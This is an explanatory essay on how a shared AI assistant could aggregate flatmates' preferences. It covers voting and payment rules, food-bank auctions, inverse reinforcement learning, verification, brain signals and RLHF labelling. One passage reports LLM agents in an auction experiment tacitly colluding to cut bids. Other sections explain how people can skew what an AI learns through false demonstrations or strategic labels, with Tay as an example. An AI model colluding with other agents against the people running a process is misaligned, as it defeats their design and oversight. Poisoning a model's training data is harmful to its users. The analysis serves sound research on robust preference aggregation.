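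The tax protects only the vote from manipulation. Before voting, agents declare their goals, and the system uses these to draw up the list of options. If it also used the goals to narrow the list to a single best option, an agent could get its favourite arrangement by adding false goals. Agents could also gain by misstating their goals if the system gave more work to those whose goals the result satisfied, so it has to fix the division of work beforehand. A follow-up paper, *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents*, adds that the Clarke tax gives agents no privacy about their preferences and requires a central vote counter. People who share an assistant would face the same loss of privacy. Ephrati and Rosenschein (1996) returned to the proposal in *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems*.

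### Groups that lie together

Ephrati and Rosenschein left the problem of collusion among agents for later work. Green and Laffont give an example in which three people decide on a project worth −3 to one of them and +1 to each of the others. Honest reports add up to −1, so the group rejects it. If the two supporters each claim +3, the total is +3 and the project goes ahead. Neither supporter pays anything, because removing just one of their reports would leave a total of 0, and a tie is enough for the project to go ahead.

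The plan can go wrong if the opponent reports −5. The project still goes ahead, but each supporter's report is now decisive, and each has to pay 2 for a project worth 1 to them. Colluders in a large population do best by each reporting their average true value multiplied by the number of colluders, so they also need to know how many people are colluding.

Green and Laffont prove that no efficient and strategy-proof payment rule can prevent all collusion, even if only groups of one particular size can form. If the assistant knows who is colluding, it can treat them as a single person. Otherwise, the best protection is a large population. In their model, the chance that any group could gain more than a trivial amount per member approaches zero as the population grows, provided the group's size stays well below the square root of the population.

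Collusion is sometimes harmless. If Anna and Carl both claim that they care only about the sitting room, neither claim alone changes the choice, so neither of them pays and each gets the full 0.4. But they can do this only because they already know which plan is best for them, which the assistant was supposed to find out.

AI agents might find collusion easier than people do. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), AI agents bid for a resource and each received a share proportional to its bid. Bidders can save money by holding back together under this rule, as they can under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. At the competitive equilibrium, two agents each bid 0.5 and earn a profit of 0.5. By the third round of one run, the agents had cut their bids to 0.1 and 0.2 without communicating, and the lower bidder was earning 0.57.

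The prompt explained that lower bids would benefit everyone and told the agents to punish any agent that stopped cooperating, so the experiment is stronger evidence that agents can carry out this strategy than that they would think of it themselves. Agents told to maximise only their immediate profit settled at the competitive equilibrium. With more than two agents, cooperation came close to the best joint result only if the agents could see one another's individual bids, which is a reason for an assistant to keep reports private.

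### When money means different things to different people

All these payment rules assume that an extra euro is worth the same to a person however much they pay, and using them to maximise total utility assumes that it is worth the same to everyone. Suppose that 0.1 units of utility are worth 10 euros to Carl but 30 euros to Anna, who is richer. The assistant then works with these honest reports in euros:

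| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 180 | 120 | 0 |
| Carl | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 180 | 160 | 60 |

The rule chooses Anna's music room, and she pays 60 euros, which is only 0.2 units of utility to her. Nobody lies and the rule works as designed, but the flatmates don't get the plan with the highest total utility. Charging in euros provides a common unit, but it gives more weight to what richer people want.

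### Quadratic voting

*Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) proposes letting people buy as many votes as they want at a total price equal to the square of the number of votes. It suggests they pay with "voice credits", a special budget for voting, although much of the theory assumes money. It presents the idea as a successor to Vickrey's scheme, which experience and Vickrey's own warnings suggested was usually impractical.

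The method applies to choices between two options. Suppose Anna, Carl and a third flatmate vote on whether to keep a piano. Keeping it is worth 60 euros to Anna, and removing it is worth 20 euros to each of the other two. Everyone thinks each extra vote has a one-in-ten chance of changing the result, so an extra vote is worth 6 euros to Anna and 2 euros to each of the others.

Anna's first three votes cost 1, 3 and 5 euros, and a fourth would cost 7, so she buys three for a total of 9 euros. The others each buy one vote, because a second would cost them 3 euros. The piano stays by three votes to two. This is the right outcome because keeping the piano is worth 60 euros to Anna and costs the others 40, but a simple majority vote would have removed it.

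In general, if a preference is worth *v* and each vote changes the result with probability *p*, buying *x* votes yields a net gain of *vpx* − *x*². The best number to buy is *x* = *vp*/2, which is proportional to the strength of the preference. A constant price wouldn't have this effect. At 3 euros a vote, Anna would buy as many as she could and the others would buy none. An earlier draft of *Quadratic Voting* proves that the quadratic price is the only one that is always efficient if people take the price of influence as given.

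That condition requires everyone to use the same *p*. If Anna thought that her votes had only a one-in-thirty chance of mattering, she would buy one vote and lose the piano. People in a household can also often predict the result. If Anna knew that the others would buy one vote each, she would need only slightly more than two votes, for just over 4 euros, and the others would have a reason to anticipate that. The working paper version of *Quadratic Voting* shows that these problems fade as the group grows, provided that people's values are private and independent of one another. The loss generally shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of voters.

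Extra accounts are a problem here too, because three votes cost 9 euros from one account but only 3 euros from three separate accounts.

Recent criticism concerns votes about facts. Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas, in *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance*, consider voters who all want the right answer but aren't sure what it is. Suppose Anna is right 90 percent of the time and Carl 60 percent, and a correct decision is worth 10 to each. Carl has bought one vote and Anna none. By buying two votes, Anna could raise the chance of a correct decision from 60 to 90 percent, which is worth 3 to her. She would buy them at a constant price of 1 per vote, since they would cost 2, but at the quadratic price they cost 4, so she lets Carl decide.

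In this example, as in the paper's main analysis, a tie produces the wrong decision. Benhaim and colleagues argue that their result also holds under other tie rules, but breaking ties with a coin toss would change the result here. Anna could then buy one vote for 1 and raise the chance of a correct decision to 75 percent, a gain of 1.5. They also show that with three equally well-informed voters, neither quadratic nor constant pricing can do better than giving each voter one vote. If each voter is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78 percent of the time, and buying extra votes can only replace that majority with a single person's judgment.

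So quadratic voting is best suited to measuring how much people want something. If the flatmates actually disagree about which room would be quieter, buying votes is a poor way to find out.

### One budget for many decisions

Voice credits avoid giving richer people more influence, but they discourage exaggeration only if people can use them for something else. If Anna has 100 credits that expire after today's vote, she should spend them all. The budget has to cover many decisions, so that spending more credits on one leaves fewer for the others.

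Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein analysed this idea in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007). Suppose that every Friday Anna wants the living room for music and Carl wants it for study. The room is worth 3 to each of them in half of the weeks, chosen at random, and 1 in the other half. The assistant gives the room to whoever reports the higher value that week and tosses a coin if they report the same value.

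With no limit on claims, both flatmates say every week that it matters a lot, and each averages 1 per week. If they were honest, each would average 1.25. The assistant can get close to 1.25 by allowing each flatmate to claim a strong preference in exactly half of the weeks. Anna then does best to use her claims when she really cares.

The quota sometimes forces her to misreport, because she may care a lot in three weeks out of four. On average, 19 percent of her reports must be false over four weeks, but only about 4 percent over a hundred weeks. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that under suitable conditions the loss disappears as the number of linked decisions grows. The designer has to know how often people feel strongly, and their feelings must be independent from one decision to the next. Someone who really does care a lot every week gets no more than anyone else, an objection that also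 applies to normalisation.

Alessandra Casella's *storable votes* (2005) use a simpler budget. Each member of a group gets one vote for every decision and can save votes for later. If Anna doesn't care about this Friday, she can keep her vote and cast two next week. Nobody has to know in advance how often she feels strongly. Calculating the best strategy is difficult, but it always means casting at least as many votes when one cares more. In laboratory experiments by Casella, Andrew Gelman and Thomas Palfrey, people followed that pattern but didn't find the exact strategies. Their groups still did almost as well as theory predicted. Storable votes lose their effect at the final decision, when nobody has a reason to save a vote.

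### How American food banks bid

The charity Feeding America distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks in the United States. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes how the charity replaced a queue with an artificial currency in 2005. Prendergast, an economist, helped design the system.

Under the queue, a food bank's turn depended on how much food it had received compared with the number of poor people in its area. This divided food fairly by weight but ignored what each food bank already had. Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and knew little about the rest. It offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

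Real money would have revealed what food banks wanted but favoured those good at raising funds, so the designers created a currency called *shares*, which food banks can spend only on food in the system. Each food bank's initial budget depended on local need. Food banks bid for truckloads twice a day, and every night the system redistributes the spent shares, again according to need. The total number of shares grows with the supply of food, so that past prices remain a useful guide to bidding.

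Several rules protect smaller food banks. They can borrow shares and repay them from later allocations, and they can bid jointly for part of a truckload. Bids are sealed, so a food bank with more staff can't win by watching the auction until the last minute. If nobody wants a load, food banks can bid negative amounts and receive shares for taking it.

A food bank that overstates how much it wants cereal wins the cereal but has fewer shares left for pasta. Honest bidding still isn't quite the best strategy, because winners pay what they bid and so should bid below their true value. Prendergast argued for charging the winner the second-highest bid, which is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule applied to a single truckload. The rest of the committee preferred to have winners pay their own bids because that rule was clearer.

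The bids revealed large differences in value that the queue had hidden. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food banks with plenty of basic supplies bought small amounts of expensive food or saved their shares, which left more for the others. Food banks that mainly bought cheaper food got 66 percent more of it than under the old system, and 10 percent more of the expensive food.

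The supply of food rose by more than 50 million pounds in the first year, and *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast) puts the increase around the time of the change at roughly 100 million pounds. It is hard to know how much of this the auctions caused. About 12 million pounds a year came from food banks selling their own surplus to others for shares, which the old system didn't allow. The evidence that food went to different places is much stronger, because Prendergast could compare 64,570 auctions with the equal mix that the queue would have delivered.

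John Arnold, a food bank director on the design committee, had warned Prendergast at the start, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." He later became one of the system's keenest users. Food banks that felt unfairly treated could appeal to a committee, but none had done so by the time Prendergast wrote. The auctions were still running twice a day in 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

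Prendergast notes that systems like this are rare and gives two reasons why this one worked. More than a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that loses an auction doesn't have to wait long for another chance. Food banks also expect to take part indefinitely, which makes saved shares worth having.

### A points budget for a shared assistant

An assistant that Anna and Carl use every day would meet the first of Prendergast's conditions, since it makes many decisions for them. It could give each flatmate 100 points a month to spend on the choices they care about. It would then give them equal weight by giving them equal budgets, without having to compare their feelings directly. But Anna's points would be worth little to her in the month before she moves out, so she would spend whatever she had left even on choices she cared about only slightly.

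Copying the food banks' nightly redistribution would also work badly for two people. A food bank gets back on average about half a percent of the shares it spends, but Anna would get back half of her points, so each winning bid would lower her balance by only half the amount she bid. She would also get half of whatever Carl spent, so she could propose noisy parties she didn't want just to make him use up his points preventing them. The household would do better to issue a fixed number of new points each month and cancel the ones they spend.

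Somebody would have to decide the size of each budget. Feeding America can rely on poverty figures that food banks don't control, but a household has no similar measure. The company that makes the assistant could set equal budgets by default and let the flatmates change them by agreement. In a firm, the employer would probably decide, and could give senior staff more points while still calling the assistant impartial.

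Equal budgets are also sometimes unfair. If Carl falls ill and needs quiet for a month, he may run out of points through no fault of his own. If the assistant gives extra points to anyone who says they need them, both flatmates have a reason to exaggerate their needs. Letting Carl borrow points from later months, as small food banks can, would avoid this because faking an emergency would leave him fewer points later. It would not help someone with a permanent illness, who would need a larger budget and some way to prove the illness.

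Bidding takes effort too. Food banks have staff to bid on about 50 truckloads a day, but few people would want to bid on every song, meal and thermostat setting. The assistant could bid for them using its own estimate of how much each choice matters, but Anna and Carl could then gain by influencing that estimate.

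## Inferring wants from behaviour instead of asking

If Anna can gain by influencing the assistant's estimate of what she wants, the assistant might do better to ignore what she says and watch what she does. A capable AI could observe thousands of her choices, and many of them would be inconvenient to fake.

### What behaviour reveals

The usual method is *inverse reinforcement learning*. The AI assumes that a person acts to get as much reward as possible, perhaps with some mistakes, and looks for the rewards that best explain the behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this method and a similar one from economics. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off things like traffic, distance and hills. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16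 to 24 percent.

Rawat and Rust stress that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If Anna uses the living room for music every evening, her utilities for the three plans could be (0.6, 0.4, 0) or (0.9, 0.1, 0), and the assistant needs to know which. It would learn more from what she does when music requires some sacrifice, such as spending an hour moving furniture.

Anna's behaviour also depends on the people around her. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) points out that watching someone interact with one fixed policy reveals their preferences only under that interaction. If Carl always leaves the room when Anna starts to play, the assistant can't tell how much she would give up to keep playing if he objected.

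More observation can reduce these problems as long as Anna behaves naturally. But once she knows the assistant is learning from her, she can exaggerate through her behaviour too.

### Misleading an AI that learns from several people

Fickinger and colleagues tested this in the first of their two 2020 papers. Their robot infers a single set of rewards from several people's combined demonstrations, then acts to maximise those rewards. It represents each demonstration by its *features*, such as how many hours of music it contains, and assumes that reward is a weighted sum of the features.

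The robot chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. If its current weights predict less music than people played, a higher weight on music will fit the data better. The robot therefore keeps adjusting the weights until the features it predicts match the average of the demonstrations, so anyone who can move this average can change what the robot learns.

The best lie follows Dora's thermostat formula, with a list of features in place of a temperature. If φ* is what a person wants the robot to aim for and φⱼ is what another person demonstrates, the liar's ideal demonstration is

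φ = *N*φ* − Σφⱼ.

But a demonstration also has to be physically possible. Suppose Anna wants three hours of music in a four-hour evening and Carl wants one. If both are honest, the average is two hours. To raise it to three, Anna would have to play for 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 hours. She can play for at most four, which raises the average to 2.5.

A computer can find the closest possible demonstration by working out how often the person should be in each situation and take each action there. The rules of the environment set linear limits on these frequencies, and the program minimises the squared distance between the demonstration's features and the ideal ones. Computers can solve this standard problem in *polynomial time*, meaning the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

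Fickinger and colleagues tried the attack in a simulated grid of five by six squares, where two people each demonstrated one 40-step route. Each square had three features, which the second person weighted at 0.9, 1 and 0. The second person did best by taking their honestly preferred route when the first person cared only about the first feature. When the first person cared only about the third feature, which was worthless to the second, the second person did better by taking a misleading route, which changed both the rewards the robot inferred and the route the robot took.

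Methods for learning from several people don't usually test for this. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), a natural approach is to assume that everyone shares the same rewards and that their demonstrations differ in noise or reliability. An AI built this way could mistake Anna's four hours of music for a clumsy attempt to get the same thing Carl wants.

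Fickinger and colleagues compare the attack they describe to what happened to Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. In less than 24 hours, a group of pranksters trained it to mix racist comments into its posts. Tay's users knew that they were influencing a learning system, and the pranksters wanted something different from what Microsoft and other users wanted. Fickinger and colleagues liken the pranksters' highly racist messages to exaggerated demonstrations that pull a compromise towards the person giving them. The pranksters also sent a huge number of messages, which is closer to opening extra accounts.

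Tay is an imperfect example, though. *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (The Hacker News, 2016) reported that users produced some of the tweets by asking Tay to repeat what they wrote. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. The episode shows that a few users can corrupt a system that learns from everyone, but a bot that repeats an insult on request hasn't inferred anything about what people want.

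### Making demonstrations matter

Lying with behaviour has a cost that lying with words doesn't. If Anna plays music for four hours when she wanted three, she has to live through the extra hour. In their second paper, Fickinger and colleagues use this cost to keep people honest. They call a setting *collegial* if people obtain a large enough share of their rewards through their own actions, and they assume that each person maximises

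β × (reward from their own demonstration) + (reward from what the robot does).

The weight β measures how much the person cares about the demonstration's direct consequences relative to the robot's behaviour. If β is 0, the person cares about the demonstration only as a message to the robot.

Suppose all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M*. Fickinger and colleagues prove that honesty is always best if β is greater than *M*. For a single choice, demonstrating anything other than one's favourite loses at least 1 unit of reward, which is more than *M* after multiplying by β. The robot's choice can't be worth more than *M*, so no lie can recover the loss. For a task with many steps, the same argument works only if *M* caps the reward for the whole task. The result holds however the robot uses the demonstrations. Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply, because people care about their own actions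 as well as the final outcome.

If rewards needn't be whole numbers, β must be greater than *M*/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best. For Anna and Carl, *M* is 0.6 and γ is 0.2, so β has to be above 3.

A smaller β can still prevent many lies. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people who choose among three options by simple vote, with ties broken at random. Each person's utilities sum to 1. People have a reason to vote strategically under one third of all possible utilities when β = 0, but under only one ninth when β = 1.

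Suppose Anna and Carl are joined by a flatmate whose favourite is the sitting room. Each demonstrates a plan by having the room that way for an evening, and the assistant adopts the plan with the most demonstrations. If Anna demonstrates the music room, all three plans tie, and a random choice is worth 1/3 to her. If she demonstrates the sitting room, it wins and gives her 0.4. With β = 0, she gains 0.07 by lying. But an evening in the sitting room lowers her payoff by 0.2β, so she is honest once β is above 1/3. This is much lower than the general guarantee of 3, which must hold for every rule and every set of demonstrations.

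In the simulated grid, the second person became honest when β was above about 100, and total welfare then rose significantly. This threshold isn't comparable with the threshold of *M*. The program that calculated the person's best route balanced their reward against a squared distance between features, so the threshold of β depends on the units of both.

Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have avoided its problems by learning from people's work accounts, where posting abuse has consequences. That would probably have stopped the pranksters. It would also have taught Tay what people write when their employer may be reading, which often differs from what they would like to say.

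### Honest favourites are not enough

Even honest demonstrations may lack the information the assistant needs. If Anna demonstrates a music room and Carl a study, the assistant again knows only their favourites. In their first paper, Fickinger and colleagues prove that a robot helping one person can learn the best action from that person's choices, but when it helps several people, its losses can keep growing for as long as it acts.

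Their solution is to let people act more than once. The robot invites each person in turn to choose an action, but carries it out only if that person hasn't chosen it before. People prefer their rewards sooner, so they start with their favourite and work down, which reveals their whole ranking. The robot gives an option 1 point each time somebody chooses it first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. Half the time, it then chooses an option at random. Otherwise, it draws one with probability proportional to its points.

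With *K* options, the best possible total utility is at most √(*K* log *K*) times what this method achieves on average, up to a constant factor. This is a weak guarantee, since √(*K* log *K*) is about 21 for a hundred options. For Anna and Carl, the music room and the study each get 4/3 points and the sitting room gets 1. The assistant then picks the sitting room only 30 percent of the time, and each flatmate gets 0.33 on average, compared with 0.3 from a coin toss between their favourites and 0.4 from always picking the sitting room.

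### When the assistant does most of the work

People stay honest under the collegial method only if their actions matter enough compared with the assistant's, but an assistant is most useful when it does most of the work. In their first paper, Fickinger and colleagues note that the weight on people's actions rises with the number of demonstrations and falls each time the assistant acts. If this weight is small enough, Gibbard's theorem applies again.

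In the example with three flatmates, suppose Anna demonstrates for *k* evenings and the assistant's plan then lasts *n* evenings. Then β is *k*/*n*, so she is honest only if *k* is more than a third of *n*. If the plan will last a year, *k* must be at least 122. If each of the three flatmates has the room for that long in turn, the trial will last a year too.

Sellers have the same problem when they try to learn what a buyer will pay. Suppose a buyer values an advertising slot at 5 euros and refuses it at 4. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) measures the cost of such a lie as the gap between value and price, here 1 euro. If the refusal persuades the seller to charge 3 euros for the next hundred slots, the buyer saves 100 euros. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) found pricing methods that make the seller's loss per sale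 negligible over time if buyers care less about later purchases than earlier ones. If buyers value all purchases equally, the seller's total loss grows in proportion to the number of sales under any method.

This may also explain why Google could learn from travellers. A driver who took a slow route to mislead the company would lose time immediately and have almost no effect on an estimate based on 110 million trips. Two flatmates have far more influence over their assistant, which will act for them for years.

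The assistant could rely more on behaviour that is hard to fake. Digital lenders already use people's mobile phone records to estimate whether they will repay a loan. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes a method that anticipates how people will change their behaviour, taking into account how hard each change would be for them. In a field experiment in Kenya, its decisions were more accurate than those of standard machine learning. This goes further than discounting exaggerated reports, because faking behaviour takes effort. It helps only if some informative behaviour is hard to fake, and Anna could pretend to dislike the sitting room just by staying in her bedroom.

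### Checking claims

The assistant could instead accept people's statements and check only those that affect the decision. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) works out the best way to do this when a group is choosing between a new policy and the status quo, and nobody can make payments. Each person either casts an ordinary vote, which counts for a fixed amount, or makes a specific claim about how much the policy matters to them. A specific claim can count for more than a vote, but the decision-maker first subtracts the cost of checking it. The decision-maker then checks every claim that changes the result. If a claim is false, the person who made it gets the outcome they didn't want.

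Suppose Anna wants to bring a piano into the flat, and two flatmates cast ordinary votes against it, which count for 20 points each. Anna claims the piano is worth 60 points to her. The assistant subtracts 5 points for a check, so her claim counts for 55 and outweighs the other two votes, which total 40. She would have lost with an ordinary vote, so her claim is decisive and the assistant checks it. If she lied, the flat doesn't get a piano.

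Nobody gains by lying under this rule, but its decisions aren't perfect. It treats all fairly weak preferences as equally strong, and it gives too little weight to claims that take a lot of work to check. Erlanson and Kleiner show that these errors are worth accepting because they reduce the number of checks.

Their method requires private information that rests on hard facts, and they say the usual assumption that private information can't be checked is most suitable for preferences. The assistant can look up the date if Carl says he needs quiet for an exam, but it may have nothing to look up if Anna says she would hate the sitting room. It can often verify the reason for a preference without learning how strong the preference is.

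### Reading values from brain activity

Krajbich and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value*, tried to measure more directly how much people value a *public good*, something that benefits everyone in a group whether or not they pay for it. People have a reason to understate this value if reporting a higher one means paying a higher tax.

Ten people took part one at a time in a brain scanner. In each of 50 rounds, the experimenters gave them a value for an abstract public good, either low (0 to 2 dollars) or high (8 to 10 dollars). Each person reported a high or low value, and a computer program predicted from brain activity whether the person had seen a high or a low value. The experimenters later combined different people's decisions to form groups of 5 to 25 members. The good cost 5 dollars per member, and a group bought it if the reported values together exceeded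 the total cost. If the group bought the good, each member paid or received the following amount, plus an adjustment, equal for all members, that made the payments cover the cost.

| | Program predicts high | Program predicts low |
|---|---|---|
| Person reports high | Pays $1 | Pays $16 |
| Person reports low | Pays $30 | Receives $20 |

Suppose the program is right with probability *p*. A person with a high value pays on average 16 − 15*p* dollars for an honest report and 50*p* − 20 dollars for a lie, so honesty is cheaper if *p* is above about 0.55. At 60 percent accuracy, an honest report costs 7 dollars on average and a lie costs 10. People with low values do better by being honest even if the program is no more accurate than chance.

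People with high values reported them honestly 99.5 percent of the time, and people with low values did so 96.5 percent of the time. The groups achieved 93 percent of the greatest possible benefit. Without brain data, the best rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy, balances the budget and leaves nobody worse off for taking part would have achieved 23 percent.

The program contributed less to this result than it appears from the figures. The experimenters truthfully told participants that it had been right 60 percent of the time in an earlier experiment, and participants guessed that it would be right 64 percent of the time for them. It was right 56 percent of the time, only one and a half standard errors better than chance. At that rate, a person with a high value gains just 40 cents by being honest, before the adjustment. Participants saw no results during the experiment, so they could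 not discover this. The instructions had also explained, with calculations, that honesty would earn them the most money.

A household assistant would also face a harder task. The program learned to predict a person's value in one round from that person's other 49 rounds. The experimenters knew the right answers for those rounds because they had assigned the values. Nobody can give the assistant 49 correct examples of how much Anna really wants something.

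Real preferences may also look different in the brain. Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015), in *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, asked people how much they valued environmental proposals. The answers didn't correlate with activity in the brain areas that usually track value. The researchers suggest that people may think about such proposals differently, or that different people use different strategies. The problem could therefore lie with the brain measure or with the stated values, and an assistant couldn't easily tell which.

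### How accurate a signal has to be

In a doctoral thesis, Krajbich (2011) proves that almost any informative signal can make honesty the best strategy if the payments are large enough. Suppose the assistant fines Anna whenever a signal contradicts her report, and the signal is right with probability *p*. She pays the fine with probability 1 − *p* if she is honest and *p* if she lies. To outweigh a gain of *g* from lying, the fine must be greater than

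*g*/(2*p* − 1).

The table shows what this means for Anna's gain of 0.2 from exaggerating when each person's numbers must sum to 1.

| Accuracy of the signal | Fine must exceed | Chance that an honest Anna pays it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.25 | 10% |
| 60% | 1 | 40% |
| 51% | 10 | 49% |

The assistant could refund the average fine in advance, so that Anna loses nothing in the long run. But with a signal that is right 51 percent of the time, she would still have a nearly even chance of paying a fine worth more than sixteen times as much as her music room. Few people would agree to such a gamble, even though a weak signal is enough in theory.

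The proof also assumes finitely many possible values, but Anna's score for the sitting room could be any number, and a signal may hardly distinguish 0.40 from 0.39. Krajbich concedes that honesty can then be only approximately best, so Anna might still exaggerate slightly.

Two further experiments in the thesis used signals simulated by a computer. In one, 50 students had a value of 1 or 9 dollars, and the signal was right 80 percent of the time. They reported their value honestly in 98 percent of cases when it was 1 dollar and in 88 percent when it was 9. But 22 percent of them voted against using the scheme when they had the low value, even though they could expect to gain from it.

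In the other experiment, 30 students had values from 1 to 20, and the signal could be wrong by up to 10 in either direction. Each student paid the squared difference between their report and the signal, minus the average squared difference for the other students. Students understated their values by an average of 5.5 without these payments and 0.02 with them. The instructions again explained that honesty was the best strategy, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have worked that out themselves.

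### The cost in privacy

Brain scans are expensive and intrusive, so Krajbich suggests looking for cheaper signals such as pupil size, skin conductance and facial muscle activity. A household device with a camera might be able to measure some of these. The theorem also covers ordinary information about people's past behaviour, as long as they can't learn what the signal is or manipulate it. Krajbich concludes that somebody would have to collect such data covertly.

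This is a serious problem for a shared assistant. If Anna knows which behaviour the assistant uses to judge her reports, she can change that behaviour, but if she doesn't know, she can't meaningfully consent to being watched. Brain activity may be harder to control, but it could reveal much more about her than her opinion of the living room.

Checking fewer people would reduce the intrusion. Krajbich shows that the assistant can check a random fraction *q* of them and multiply the payments by 1/*q*, which preserves the average incentive but increases the risk for anyone it checks. Caltech reported that Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers behind the brain-scanning experiment, could imagine a government deciding on a new highway by scanning a random sample of the people who would benefit, instead of holding a vote.

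Erlanson and Kleiner's rule would also leave most people in a large group unchecked, because few individual claims change the result. In the living-room example, however, Anna's and Carl's honest reports each change the choice, so the assistant would have to check both.

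## Training one model on many people's feedback

Developers already train language models on many people's judgments, mostly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method usually treats the people giving feedback as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared right answer, although the disagreements may be real conflicts over what the model should do.

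### From comparisons to a trained model

People called *labellers* see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer pools these comparisons and uses them to fit a *reward model*, a program that scores answers. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for behaving too differently from the original model.

The usual reward model assumes that labellers are more consistent when one answer is much better than the other. If two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, it predicts that a labeller will pick the first with probability

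1/(1 + *e*^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50 percent chance of winning a comparison. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 percent. Fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted win rate matches its actual one. Halpern and colleagues show that with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the scores rank the answers by win rate. This is the ranking given by the Borda count, the points system under which Anna's and Carl's three plans tied.

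A false comparison raises one answer's win rate and lowers the other's. Someone who supplies 1 percent of the comparisons involving an answer can move its win rate by at most one percentage point. But a small change in scores can have a large effect if the last stage of training strongly favours the top answer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) concluded from the link to the Borda count that labellers have an incentive to misreport.

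Suppose Anna and Carl compare the three living-room plans many times, and the assistant adopts the plan with the highest score. If we multiply their utilities by five to fit the formula, Anna, if honest, picks the music room (A) over the sitting room (B) 73 percent of the time, B over the study (C) 88 percent of the time, and A over C 95 percent of the time. Carl's choices are the reverse. The table shows the plans' win rates.

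| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 46% | 57% | 46% |
| Anna always picks the plan she prefers | 54% | 54% | 42% |
| Both always pick the plan they prefer | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, A is ahead of B by half a percentage point, so Anna gets her music room. To get this result, she only has to hide her hesitation, which was the assistant's evidence that B was nearly as good as A. She still always picks the plan she likes more. If Carl does the same, all three plans tie, and a random choice is worth 0.33 to each of them instead of 0.4.

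When labellers never hesitate, the comparisons contain much less information about intensity. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per person, a developer can't distinguish an indifferent population from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person are enough under some conditions. The time a labeller takes to answer may also help, although Anna could learn to answer quickly.

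### When honest labelling is best

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about pooled feedback. In their model, every question has two possible answers, and the trained AI gives each answer with the probability the reward model predicts. They prove that everyone fares the same on average as if the AI picked a labeller at random for each question and copied that person's choice.

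If labellers always pick the answer they prefer, nobody has a reason to lie, because a false label only raises the chance of the answer they like less. If each labeller also supplies the same share of the labels on every question, the method amounts to random dictatorship. This doesn't contradict the example above, where Anna gained by hiding her hesitation and the highest-scoring of three plans always won.

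The result depends on the AI continuing to mix its answers in those proportions. Halpern and colleagues describe how stronger training can concentrate a model's output on a few high-scoring answers, and the proof doesn't cover a model trained that way. The proof also requires the training questions to resemble the ones the model will later face.

Even when the result holds, random dictatorship can be wasteful. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can lose almost all of the possible benefit. The worst cases involve a few people who care intensely and a large majority that leans slightly the other way. The researchers didn't find this pattern in four sets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The losses in those datasets were limited.

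### What a single strategic labeller can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who care how the finished model behaves. Each of *k* labellers compares *n* pairs of answers that the developer chose. A labeller's reward from an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and a strategic labeller can respond as if their weights were different. The developer wants the model that gives labellers the highest average reward.

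One of their examples has two labellers and two features, which we can call detail and warmth. The first labeller values only detail and the second only warmth, each with a weight of 1. Answer *a* has 0.5 of each feature, and answer *b* has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. If both labellers are honest, *a* wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the two labellers' weights on warmth cancel, and *b* wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first labeller's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

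Like Anna when she lied about the sitting room, the first labeller understates how much they like a compromise in order to get their favourite. A similar lie succeeds against MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to do as well as possible for the worst-off labeller.

The damage can be far greater than the liar's gain. Suppose ten labellers each get about 0.1 from one answer, and an eleventh gets nothing from it. A second answer is worth 0.001 to the eleventh and nothing to the others, and it is full of emoji, which nobody cares about. If the method allows weights of up to 1, the eleventh labeller can falsely report a weight of 1 on emoji, and the second answer narrowly wins. The true total reward falls from about 1 to 0.001.

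This extreme case, adapted from their proof, works because one person can report a preference as strong as ten other people's real preferences combined. Normalising every labeller's weights to the same overall length would prevent this, but the lie about warmth would still succeed.

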